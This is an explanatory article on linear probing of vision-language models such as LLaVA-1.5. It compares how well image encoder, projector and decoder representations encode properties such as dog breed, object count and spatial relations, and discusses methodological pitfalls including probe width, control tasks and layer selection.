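# Linear probing of multimodal models: comparing visual, text and language-decoder representations

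## What does a linear probe read, and from which parts of the model?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a finished neural network, without changing the network, to test whether they can read some property of the input from those vectors. Examples are the colour of an object, the number of objects in a photograph and the breed of a dog. Probes are especially useful on vision-language models, which take an image and a text and produce text. An image passes in order through the parts of such a model, which developers often train separately. Researchers can train one probe on the output of each part and compare the scores to find where a property is available and where it becomes hard to recover. This requires access to the internal vectors, so most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

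A linear probe on a model's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into vectors, can identify what an image shows even when the model itself answers wrongly. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, on fifteen breeds from Stanford Dogs, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The probe identified the correct breed in 91.9% of the test images. When asked to choose from a list of the fifteen breeds, the model was right for 19.9%, where guessing would give 6.6%.

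The part that connects the encoder to the language component may have distorted the breed information. The language component may have dropped it along the way, or carried it to the end and failed to put it into words. It is also possible that nothing was lost and the probe was better prepared, since it learned from about 1,500 photographs labeled by breed, while the model had only the question.

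Better preparation is probably only part of the explanation. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) compared models with their own image encoders without training a probe. The encoder picked the candidate name that best matched the image. On five-way questions about flowers, pets, food and everyday objects, the model Molmo averaged 68.4% and its encoder 86.7%. The best model tested, Qwen2-VL-Chat, scored 4.6 points below its encoder.

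The size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the question. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also used Stanford Dogs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.8% on its multiple-choice questions, against 80.7% for a linear probe on the model's visual features. The newer Qwen2.5-VL did better on multiple choice, with 96.7% against 79.1% for the probe. The multiple-choice questions offer a short list of options, while the probe has to choose among all the breeds in the dataset, so these scores don't show that Qwen2.5-VL knows more about dogs than its encoder passes on. The same LLaVA model scored 19.9% with one way of asking about Stanford Dogs and 68.8% with another, so comparisons need to take into account what each score measures.

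### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It begins by looking up an embedding for each token, a vector of fixed length stored in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update for the token at position *i* in layer *l* as

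h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where *a* is the output of the attention step and *f* that of the feed-forward step. The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state of token *i* at layer *l*. Layer 0 means the embeddings before any processing, a numbering that Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, also follow.

In these language models, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. To produce the next word, the model multiplies the last token's final-layer hidden state by a matrix that gives one score per vocabulary item, then converts the scores to probabilities. The last token before the answer is called the answer position. It is important for probing because the model produces the first word of the answer directly from that token's hidden state.

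Transformer image encoders work in much the same way, with small square patches of the image in place of words. They have no causal mask, so every patch can draw on every other. The vector for a patch showing a dog's ear may therefore also contain information about the tail or the sofa behind the dog.

### The probe as a formula

Let *h* be a vector with *d* entries taken from somewhere in the model, and let there be *K* possible labels. The probe has a matrix *W* with *K* rows and *d* columns, and a list *b* of *K* numbers. Its prediction is

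ŷ = argmax (Wh + b)

The vector *Wh* + *b* contains one score per label, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. Each row of *W* is a direction in the model's vector space, and the probe measures how far *h* extends along it. The boundary between any two labels is flat.

Researchers fit *W* and *b* by logistic regression, keeping the model's own weights frozen. They convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function and choose *W* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For a numerical property, such as an object's horizontal position, researchers fit *Wh* + *b* by linear regression instead.

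*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probing as a way to study the intermediate layers of image classifiers. In ResNet-50, trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, the probe's error was 0.99 on the raw input and 0.31 after the last block. Every probe predicted the same labels, so the drop in error reflects how the network transforms images into representations whose classes a linear classifier can separate more easily.

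A linear probe has far fewer parameters than the model it reads, but it can have more parameters than training examples. To classify fifteen breeds from vectors of 1,024 entries, it needs 15 × 1,024 + 15 = 15,375 parameters, about ten times the number of training photographs in the dog experiment. With vectors of 4,096 entries, it needs 61,455. Researchers therefore test probes on images kept out of training, and many also run a control task, in which they train the probe on random labels to see what it can learn by itself.

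A low score means only that this linear classifier, trained on this much data, did not find the property. The representation may still contain the property in a form that takes a more flexible classifier to detect.

### Two ways to connect images and text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a dual encoder trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. Neither encoder receives the other's input. The text vector comes from the top layer at the marker that ends the caption. A learned matrix on each side then maps the vectors into a joint space. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs and lowers that of the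 more than one billion mismatched pairs.

CLIP cannot write an answer, so a user classifies the beagle by giving the text encoder one caption per breed, such as "a photo of a beagle", and picking the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. This is a linear classifier of the form above, with the rows of *W* taken from the text encoder. A probe on the same image vector differs only in that *W* and *b* are fitted to labelled photographs. When the probe does better than the captions, the image vector contains information about the breed that classifying by caption does not use.

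Most current open vision-language models instead use an encoder-projector-decoder design. An image encoder, often CLIP's, produces vectors for the image patches. A projector, a small connecting network, maps these vectors to the language decoder's input width. The decoder then processes them alongside the question and generates the answer. The original LLaVA (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) used a single matrix as its projector. LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the image resolution.

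How to interpret a probe depends on how the model was trained. LLaVA's training had two stages. The first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and the second trained the projector and the language model together on conversations about images. The image encoder, taken from CLIP, stayed frozen throughout. A probe on that encoder therefore measures what CLIP learned before it was connected to a language model.

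Here is the beagle's route through the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

1. The software makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, works on patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so the image becomes a grid of 24 × 24, or 576 patches.
2. The encoder outputs one vector of width 1,024 for each patch, a table of 576 × 1,024 numbers. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives these dimensions in its account of the model.
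3. The projector maps each vector to width 4,096, the width of the decoder's word embeddings. (In the 13-billion-parameter version the width is 5,120.)
4. The decoder looks up embeddings for the *M* tokens of text and joins them to the image tokens, which makes a sequence of 576 + *M* vectors.
5. The sequence passes through 32 decoder layers, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from the answer position.

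Some models reduce the number of image tokens before the decoder. Alibaba's original Qwen-VL does this with a resampler as its connector. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5 starts from a 32 × 32 grid of patches and merges each 2 × 2 block, which leaves the decoder with 256 tokens. A probe on one of those tokens therefore covers four image patches, compared with one for a LLaVA token.

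"CLIP probes" in two papers can be trained on different vectors, because "the output of the image encoder" can mean several things. Liu and colleagues tried LLaVA with the patch vectors from before the encoder's last layer and from after it. CLIP's own final embedding is different from both. It lies in the joint space with the captions, so for ViT-L/14 it has 768 entries, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025).

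### What "text space" means

The projector gives image tokens the same width as word embeddings, and the decoder receives them in the same sequence as words, so some papers call the projected tokens "text space". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes them as prefix tokens, extra context placed before the text. They still differ from words. Neo and colleagues point out that the vocabulary items nearest to the projector's output give no sensible interpretation of it, and that image tokens typically have much larger norms (vector lengths) than text tokens.

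Other researchers use "text representation" to mean the output of a separate text encoder. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, trained one set of probes on CLIP's image vectors and another on its caption vectors. Given the caption "blue cylinder and red cube", a text probe must identify the colour of the cube. A high score shows that the caption vector retains which colour the caption gave to each object. Because the text probe uses no image, its score doesn't show whether the model can recognise colours in images.

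*Response Wide Shut?* uses the label "text" inconsistently. In its main results tables, "VL Proj" means the projected tokens and "text" means the model's written answer. In its table of control tasks and one of its tables on corrupted images, "Text" means the projected tokens. A reader who assumes the label has the same meaning in every table will compare the wrong columns.

The sections that follow use four fixed names.

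| Name | What the probe reads | Size | What can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual space | Image encoder outputs, before any projection | 576 × 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5 7B | The image |
| Text-encoder space | Output of a separate text encoder | One vector of 768 in CLIP ViT-L/14; absent from LLaVA | The caption |
| Projection space | Image tokens after the projector | 576 × 4,096 in LLaVA-1.5 7B | The image |
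| Decoder space | Hidden states of the language decoder | (576 + *M*) × 4,096 at each layer | The image, the text or both, depending on position |

Researchers compare probe scores with the model's text response, which is not one of the four spaces. Three of those spaces contain many vectors per input, so researchers either choose the vector at one position or combine the vectors into one (pooling), usually by averaging.

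### Present, seen and used

When a probe predicts the breed from a representation space with accuracy far above chance, people tend to draw one of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the property is *present*, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from these vectors, on new examples, better than a stated baseline. A well-controlled probe score supports this claim directly. Alain and Bengio designed the method to test whether this part of the model contains any information about a given factor.

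A stronger claim is that the property came from the image. This is true in visual and projection space, which receive only the image as input, although the probe may be using the background instead of the dog if, for example, most beagles in the dataset stand on grass. It is false in text-encoder space, because the text encoder never receives the image. In decoder space, it depends on the token position. When the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents hidden states at image positions from depending on the question. At question positions and at the answer position, a probe may be reading the picture, the wording of the question, or the decoder's expectations about which answers are likely. LLaVA's developers randomised whether the image came before or after the first question in training, so the order has to be checked in each experiment. Chandhok and colleagues found that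 Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, named the right breed 11.6% of the time without an image, a little above the 6.6% expected from guessing.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property to produce its response, and even high probe accuracy cannot establish this. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem to training the model on one task and the probe on another, since training the probe doesn't involve what the model does with its vectors. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, making it useless for the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the resulting model. Conversely, a model could rely on a property that no linear probe finds, because decoder layers contain non-linear operations.

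The mismatch also occurs with visual information. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), probes recovered properties of diagrams from the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and from the image positions of its decoder, but some of those signals did not reach the final layer, where the model forms its answer.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how its output changes. Neo and colleagues took images in which LLaVA-1.5 had correctly identified an object, and replaced the image tokens at the object's location with the average token from 50,000 other images. When they replaced the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of its descriptions and got 87% of open questions about it wrong. Replacing a similar number of random tokens did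 much less damage. I find this convincing evidence that the model uses the tokens at those positions. It doesn't show that the model uses the particular direction a breed probe would find there, because the replacement removes everything the tokens held, including the dog's colour, its outline and anything else the decoder might have been using.

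## When are probe scores from two spaces comparable?

Chandhok and colleagues also trained a breed probe on the projected image tokens of LLaVA-1.5. It identified the breed of 88.7% of the test dogs, against 91.9% for the probe on the image encoder. The projector may have blurred some of the differences between breeds. But the probe on the projected tokens also had vectors four times as wide and no more photographs to learn from, which alone can lower accuracy by a few points. Whether the projector caused the drop depends on how the researchers ran the two probes.

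In a probing experiment, researchers usually choose a labelled property, extract hidden states, reduce them to one vector per example, normalise the vectors, fit the probe with a penalty on large weights, choose a layer on development data (examples set aside for such choices), and test on examples not used in any earlier step. Any of these steps can favour one space for reasons unrelated to what the model encodes there.

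### From labels to one vector per example

Probe scores from two spaces are comparable only if the probes use the same examples and labels, and a baseline that suits those labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained a linear probe on the text model GPT-2 to decide whether two phrases in a sentence refer to the same thing. It scored 81.2%. Guessing between the two labels at random gives 50%, but always choosing the more common one gives 78.3%, so the probe added less than three points.

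A label can also be a proxy for something much easier to read. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards and asked for a set of items that met several constraints at once. They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the model's answer would be valid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a valid answer 99.75% of the time with two cards and 5.75% with eight. A probe trained on all the grids together could do well just by reading how many cards there were. Dai and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for each grid size. With eight cards, the probes reached an AUC of 0.52 to 0.61, depending on the model. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

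A decoder probe that reads answer tokens has an advantage over probes on the image encoder and projector, which run before any answer exists. Once the model has written "beagle", the breed is trivial to decode from the hidden states that follow. Dai and colleagues avoided this by reading the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting whether a text model saw a test's questions during training, also rules out hidden states computed over the answer, in its case because the probe could read how well the model does on the question instead of the property under study.

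The next step is to choose which token position to probe, or which tokens to average. Visual and projection space contain only image tokens, whereas an average over the decoder's positions mixes image and text. With 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens, a plain average gives the image 95% of the weight. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) instead averaged the image tokens and the text tokens separately, then averaged the two results, so image and text each had half the weight regardless of token count. Its text average included the chat template tokens, the fixed wording that surrounds a user's message. Both methods produce a "decoder score", but the scores are based on different mixtures of image and text. Averaging also loses some of the information in individual tokens, and it may lose more in one space than in another.

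### Scale and the penalty

To stop a probe from fitting accidents of its training set, researchers usually add a penalty on the size of the weights and minimise

L(W, b) + λ‖W‖²

where L is the classification error measure from logistic regression, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the vectors. If every vector in a space becomes ten times longer, the probe can make the same predictions with weights one tenth the size, and the penalty falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Spaces differ in scale; image tokens, for example, have large norms. Without normalisation, the same λ can therefore be a mild penalty in one space and a severe one in another.

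Standardising each entry of the vectors to mean 0 and variance 1 removes most of this difference. Dai et al. and Braun both compute the means and variances from training examples only, so that the probe gets no information about the test set. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* instead rescaled each entry by its minimum and maximum, so a single extreme value can compress all the others into a narrow range. Even after normalising, it is fairer to choose λ separately for each space, using development data and the same list of candidates.

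### What width does to a probe

A probe on wider vectors has more weights to adjust, and with enough weights it can fit anything. Thomas Cover worked out how much is enough in 1965. Take N points in a space of width d, in general position, which here means that no d + 1 of them lie on one flat surface of dimension d − 1. Give each point one of two labels at random. The probability that a linear classifier with a bias term can separate the labels perfectly is

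P(N, d) = 2^−(N−1) × Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. This is the same as the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose a researcher has 3,000 images, with one pooled vector for each. If the vectors are in general position, the probability that a linear probe can separate random binary labels equals the probability of getting at most d heads in 2,999 fair coin tosses, where d is the width of the space. At width 4,096, that of LLaVA-1.5's projection space, this probability is 1, so a probe can fit any labels, even random ones. At width 1,024, that of the image encoder, it is less than one in 10^60, because 1,024 heads is more than 17 standard deviations below the expected 1,500 or so. Random labels are separable half the time when there are 2(d + 1) images, which is 2,050 at the encoder's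 width and 8,194 at the projector's.

The result depends on the vectors being in general position. The original LLaVA's projector is a single matrix, so its output vectors span at most 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the extra width gives a probe no extra freedom. LLaVA-1.5's projector has a non-linear step, which lets the vectors span more dimensions.

Training accuracy therefore can't be used to compare these two spaces, since it could be 100% in projection space for any labels. The probe also needs a penalty on its weights, because unpenalised logistic regression has no best solution when a probe can separate its training set perfectly. Larger weights always fit slightly better, so the result depends on when the software stops.

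Extra width can lower a probe's accuracy on held-out examples. Braun simulated activations for a few hundred items in two groups that differed by the same amount at every width. The probe's accuracy was 0.652 at width 96, 0.609 at width 400 and 0.570 at width 1,200, because in wider vectors it had to estimate the signal's direction among many more irrelevant ones. This effect could produce a drop like the one from 91.9% to 88.7% between a narrow space and a wide one, so I don't think the two scores alone show whether LLaVA's projector lost anything.

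One way to check is to give both probes the same number of input dimensions. Braun recommends repeating a probe on random projections of the activations to 16, 64 and 256 dimensions, to test whether a result comes from having many dimensions and few examples. Doing this in both spaces removes the difference in dimension, though projections this small may also discard some information about the property.

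### How much training data the probe had

Another check is to train the probes on different amounts of data and see whether the gap between spaces is stable. A 2026 study of 3D reasoning did this with objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, with each object rendered from two sides. The task was to count the blocks of each of twelve colours, and an answer was correct only if all twelve counts were. The researchers probed Qwen3.5-27B before and after its connector (called the projector here). Their main probe was nonlinear, using attention to select among the tokens and a small network to produce the counts. They trained the same design in both places and tested it on the same 100 objects.

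| Training objects | Encoder output (visual space) | Connector output (projection space) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.7% | 28.0% | +13.3 points |
| 400 | 42.0% | 49.7% | +7.7 points |
| 800 | 61.7% | 65.0% | +3.3 points |

The connector appears to make colour counts much easier to read with 200 objects, but with 800 the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs of the encoder probe (standard deviation 4.8 points over three random seeds). Both curves were still rising, so neither score is the highest that its probe could reach. The wider space did better here, unlike in Braun's simulation. This is probably because the connector merges each block of four patches into one token, which leaves the probe 169 tokens per view to search instead of 676.

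In an earlier experiment, the same researchers trained linear probes on averaged vectors from only about 80 objects at a time. These probes got all twelve counts right for at most 3.5% of objects, whichever image encoder the vectors came from. The low scores weren't good evidence that the encoders lack exact counts, because a linear probe on averaged vectors from 900 objects scored 21.0% on both sides of the connector.

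The choice of probe matters as much. A third probe, which estimated colour counts for each token and added them up, reached 77.0% on the encoder's tokens, but the researchers didn't run it on the connector's output. Comparing the best encoder score, 77.0%, with the best connector score, 65.0%, would suggest that the connector loses a lot of information, which the matched comparison doesn't support. No single probe was best everywhere. On the image encoder of another model, Gemma4-31B, the third probe scored 37.3% and the attention probe scored 44.7%.

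### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many parameters can learn a task itself, using the representation only to tell its inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared in the training and test texts. For example, every "dog" might be labeled a verb.

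Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Most words in the test text also appear in the training text, so memorising raises test accuracy. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a text model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was much better at memorising but barely more accurate on the real task.

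Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents grammar better.

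Image studies often keep this control's name but change the procedure. Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the labels of their images. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a multiple-choice image benchmark a random correct answer from A to D, then retrained its probes with cross-validation, which tests each probe on questions it did not train on. It reported selectivity above 25 points for all five versions of its model and took this to mean that the result was not an artefact of the probe.

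I don't think the control can support that conclusion. Words recur, but an image normally appears only once, and learning one photograph's random label doesn't help a probe predict another's. A probe of any size will therefore score near chance, about 25%, on held-out images, even if it has memorised every training label. Selectivity is then just the real accuracy minus chance. Hewitt and Liang likewise distinguish their control from earlier experiments that gave every example a random label. With images, those experiments reveal a probe's capacity, but only in its training accuracy, as in Cover's calculation.

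A control closer to the original would attach random labels to something that recurs. For a probe that predicts from photographs whether a dog belongs to a large breed, a researcher could randomly assign each of the fifteen breeds to one of two groups, train a second probe to predict the group, and test it on new photographs of the same breeds. If the second probe learned the random groups as easily as the first learned the real sizes, the first might only have learned to identify each breed and memorised which ones are large. Belinkov notes that control tasks fit properties of single words best and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere, so researchers would have to design such a control for each property.

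Even a well-designed control task is hard to use for comparing spaces, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn the random labels, so that control accuracy measures the probe. Li and colleagues tested this by running the same control task with the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights reset to random values. The linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the random one, and the accuracy of a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

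A third method trains a short prefix that makes GPT-2 output the label itself. It had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But the prefix learned the least on its own, judging by accuracy on the real part-of-speech task with the random model. It scored 13.1%, about the same as always choosing the most common label, while the linear probe scored 38.8%.

I find this objection convincing, and it matters especially for comparisons between spaces. A space that preserves the identity of its inputs well will have high control accuracy, and so low selectivity, even if it also represents the property well. The difference between the two accuracies hides this, so it is better to report both for each space.

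### The best of many layers and positions

Researchers can train a probe on any layer of a 32-layer decoder and, if the image has 576 tokens, at any of 576 positions in each layer. Papers often report the score from the best combination. If the researchers choose that combination by looking at the test scores, the reported score is partly due to luck.

Choosing the best-scoring of many positions inflates probe accuracy. Suppose a property has two equally common labels and the test set has 200 images. A probe that has learned nothing averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. If such a probe is trained at each of 576 positions and their errors are independent, the best will on average score about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly 11 points, for an accuracy of about 61%. With 2,000 test images, the increase shrinks to about 3.5 points.

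Neighbouring positions have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated and the true bonus is smaller. It still differs between spaces, because a single pooled vector from the image encoder is scored once, while a decoder's score is the best of 32 layers. Choosing the best layer can add up to 7 points under the same assumptions, which is more than the difference between spaces in the dog experiment.

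The usual remedy is to choose the layer on development data and use the test set once. When there are too few examples to set some aside, researchers can use nested cross-validation. Dai and colleagues had 400 examples for each grid size, which they split into five parts, testing on each in turn. They chose the layer by cross-validation within the other four parts, so the test part never influenced the choice. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds and reported the mean and spread.

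A permutation baseline shows how high a score can get by luck. Researchers repeatedly shuffle the labels, rerun the full procedure and record the score. If m of B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + B). The shuffled runs must include every choice that the real run included. If the paper reports the best of 32 layers, each shuffled run has to take its own best of 32, which is how Braun first sets up the test. Shuffling labels image by image exposes luck from selection and mistakes in the pipeline, but it can't measure a probe's capacity.

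The 3D study refitted each linear probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers, using the same data splits, and compared the real score with the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. It probed several encoders for whether an object's silhouette was symmetric. The standard SigLIP-2 encoder had an AUC of 0.56, above the chance level of 0.5 but below the shuffled threshold of 0.58. Qwen3.5-27B's encoder just passed, with 0.60 against 0.58. The Qwen encoder passed by a much wider margin on object volume, where the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values was 0.62, against a threshold of 0.08. The main table has 60 such comparisons and doesn't correct for their number, so about three would pass by chance even if none of the encoders held any of the properties.

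Shuffling shows only whether each space beats chance. Comparing two spaces also requires an estimate of how uncertain the difference between their scores is. Testing both probes on the same items helps, because a difficult photograph can then lower both scores. Resampling the test items while keeping the trained probes fixed is a common way to get an error bar, but it leaves out the variation that comes from training. In Braun's simulations, a test built this way gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases with no real effect, compared with 2 to 2.5% for a permutation test that refitted the probe. Baselines also need as much training data as the probes they are compared with. In one of Braun's two simulators, a baseline built from half the items raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

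The choice of score can also change the conclusion. In *Cosine Misleads*, probes on all five versions of the model had accuracy well above chance. But on three of the versions, their cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, was worse than that of a predictor that ignores the hidden states and always gives the average frequency of each answer.

### What a paper should report

For readers to compare probe scores across spaces, a paper should give:

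- the number of examples for training, development and testing, the accuracy of always choosing the commonest label, and whether images of the same object appear on both sides of a split;
- the exact layer and token positions, the pooling method, and whether the model had already written any of its answer;
- the width of each space, with scores at several training sizes;
- the normalisation, the type of probe, and how the researchers chose the penalty in each space;
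- how many layers, positions and probe designs they tried in each space, and which data they used to choose among them;
- scores for the same procedure on shuffled labels, and both accuracies for any control task;
- the uncertainty of the difference between spaces, including variation from retraining the probes;
- the result of a blank-image control, and whether each probe is input-matched or privileged.

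## What does a side-by-side comparison of the spaces find?

Chandhok and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at three points in each model and compared the scores with the model's own answers. Their study covers seven models and four tasks, and the dog-breed scores given so far come from it. The models are all old by now. CLIP and ALBEF date from 2021, CoCa from 2022, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, and LLaVA-NeXT from January 2024.

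CLIP, ALBEF and CoCa learned to match images with captions. The other four generate text. BLIP-2 joins an image encoder to a language model through a small transformer, the Q-Former. InstructBLIP has the same design but was trained further on examples of requests and good replies, which is called instruction tuning. LLaVA-NeXT is the successor to LLaVA-1.5.

The easiest task was to name an everyday object from a list of fifteen, in photographs (the Pascal VOC collection) and PaintSkills, a set of artificial scenes for testing basic visual skills. A harder version used the fifteen dog breeds and fifteen bird species. The counting task used PaintSkills scenes with one to four objects of the same kind. The spatial relations task was to identify whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. The training sets ranged from 500 bird photographs to more than 23,000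 scenes, and the test sets from 400 to 2,700 images.

In visual and projection space, the researchers averaged all of each image's token vectors and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They did the same with the tokens that come out of the language decoder. To score the text response, they asked the model a multiple-choice question and matched its reply to the closest choice, so capitalization and punctuation didn't matter.

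LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scored as follows, in percent:

| Task | Guessing | Visual space | Projection space | Decoder probe | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relations | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Breed accuracy drops by more than 60 points between the projected tokens and the decoder's output. Counting accuracy also drops, by 13 points, while spatial accuracy rises by 10.

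### The other models

All four models that generate text scored much lower on dogs in their responses than in probes of their encoder and projection spaces. The encoder probes scored between 90.4% and 93.6% and the projection probes between 87.2% and 92.6%, but the best responses, from LLaVA-NeXT, scored 31.0%. The results for birds were similar, with responses scoring between 10.0% and 34.6%.

The LLaVA models answered 90.2% and 94.1% of the Pascal VOC questions about everyday objects correctly, a few points below their encoder probes. InstructBLIP got 70.0%, and BLIP-2 got only 38.0%, although its encoder probe scored 98.0%. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 may not interpret the questions correctly because it has no instruction tuning. If so, its low score reflects a failure to follow instructions and doesn't indicate whether the decoder received the object's identity.

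On counting, the 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT answered 81% to 82% of questions correctly, while BLIP-2 scored 25.0%, the same as guessing.

Spatial accuracy rose between the visual probes and the final response only in LLaVA-1.5. The 13-billion-parameter model's responses were 74.0% accurate, while the probes on its encoder and projector scored 50.5% and 49.0%. LLaVA-NeXT fell from 49.8% in both of those spaces to 37.6% in its responses, and the responses of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP were close to guessing. Encoder probes scored between 47% and 51% in all seven models, about twice the guessing rate. A probe would score 50% if it could tell "side by side" from "one above the other" but not which object was which.

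Larger decoders were better at identifying dog breeds. LLaVA-NeXT's response accuracy on dogs rose from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 36.9% with 13 billion and 49.4% with 34 billion. The encoder probes stayed at 90% to 91%, and even the 34-billion model's responses were 37.5 points below the probe on its own projected tokens. On Pascal VOC, the 34-billion model reached 97.0%, about the same as its encoder probe. A larger decoder did not always help, since the 13-billion version of LLaVA-1.5 counted less accurately than the 7-billion version, at 73.8% against 81.0%.

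### What "response" means for CLIP, ALBEF and CoCa

The study also has a response score for the three matching models, but it measures something else. None of them wrote an answer. Chandhok and colleagues had them choose among captions, such as "There are two cats", by the same matching that CLIP uses to classify images. (CoCa does have a part that writes captions, but the test did not involve it.)

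These scores are also far below the probe scores. On dogs, CLIP dropped from 94.0% with the probe to 84.0%. It also dropped from 95.0% to 71.0% on birds and from 93.5% to 49.0% on counting. ALBEF dropped from 82.5% to 16.7% on birds.

A language decoder cannot have caused any of these results, because the test doesn't use one. The probe learned from labelled images, which were not used for the captions or for LLaVA's text response. On counting, the gap is 44.5 points for CLIP and 12 for LLaVA-1.5, so a gap between a probe and a response is poor evidence, by itself, that a decoder lost information.

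### Controls and altered images

Chandhok and colleagues tested Vicuna without images on dogs and three other tasks. It scored 8.7% on Pascal VOC, 7.7% on birds and 25.6% on spatial relations, all close to chance. LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.2%, 34.6% and 63.0% on the same three tasks, so its accuracy there must come mainly from the images. The evidence for this is weaker on dogs, where Vicuna's 11.6% is more than half of LLaVA-1.5's 19.9%.

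They also retrained LLaVA-NeXT's probes on shuffled labels. Across the three spaces, the shuffled probes scored 4.7% to 6.1% on fifteen breeds and 22.5% to 25.4% on spatial relations, both close to chance. Shuffling labels photograph by photograph is a weak test of a probe's capacity, as explained earlier, but two results are odd. On everyday objects the decoder probe scored 15.5%, more than twice the chance rate, probably because some classes are much more common than others. On counting it scored 9.0%, when chance is about 25%. This suggests uneven classes or a fault in the run, and makes the control less reliable for the decoder's counting score.

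Chandhok and colleagues also added noise, blur or snow to the Pascal VOC photographs. LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe lost 6.0 points on average, its projection probe 6.5 and its response 2.8. The researchers think the response changes less because less of the visual information reaches it in the first place, so they are wary of calling it robust. The half-point difference between the two probes is too small to support much of a conclusion about the projector.

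The background tests bear more directly on what information the probes use. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of COCO photographs with plain white, LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe rose from 76.9% to 88.7% and its response from 68.1% to 73.0%. They then blacked out the object, leaving only its silhouette. The encoder probe scored 44.3% with the silhouette on white and 60.0% with it on the original background. The background alone therefore added about 16 points to the probe's score and about 21 to the response's.

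Shape seems to matter less than texture. Reducing the photographs to edge drawings lowered the encoder probe's score by 15.6 points, while cutting them into sixteen pieces and shuffling the pieces lowered it by only 4.4.

### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

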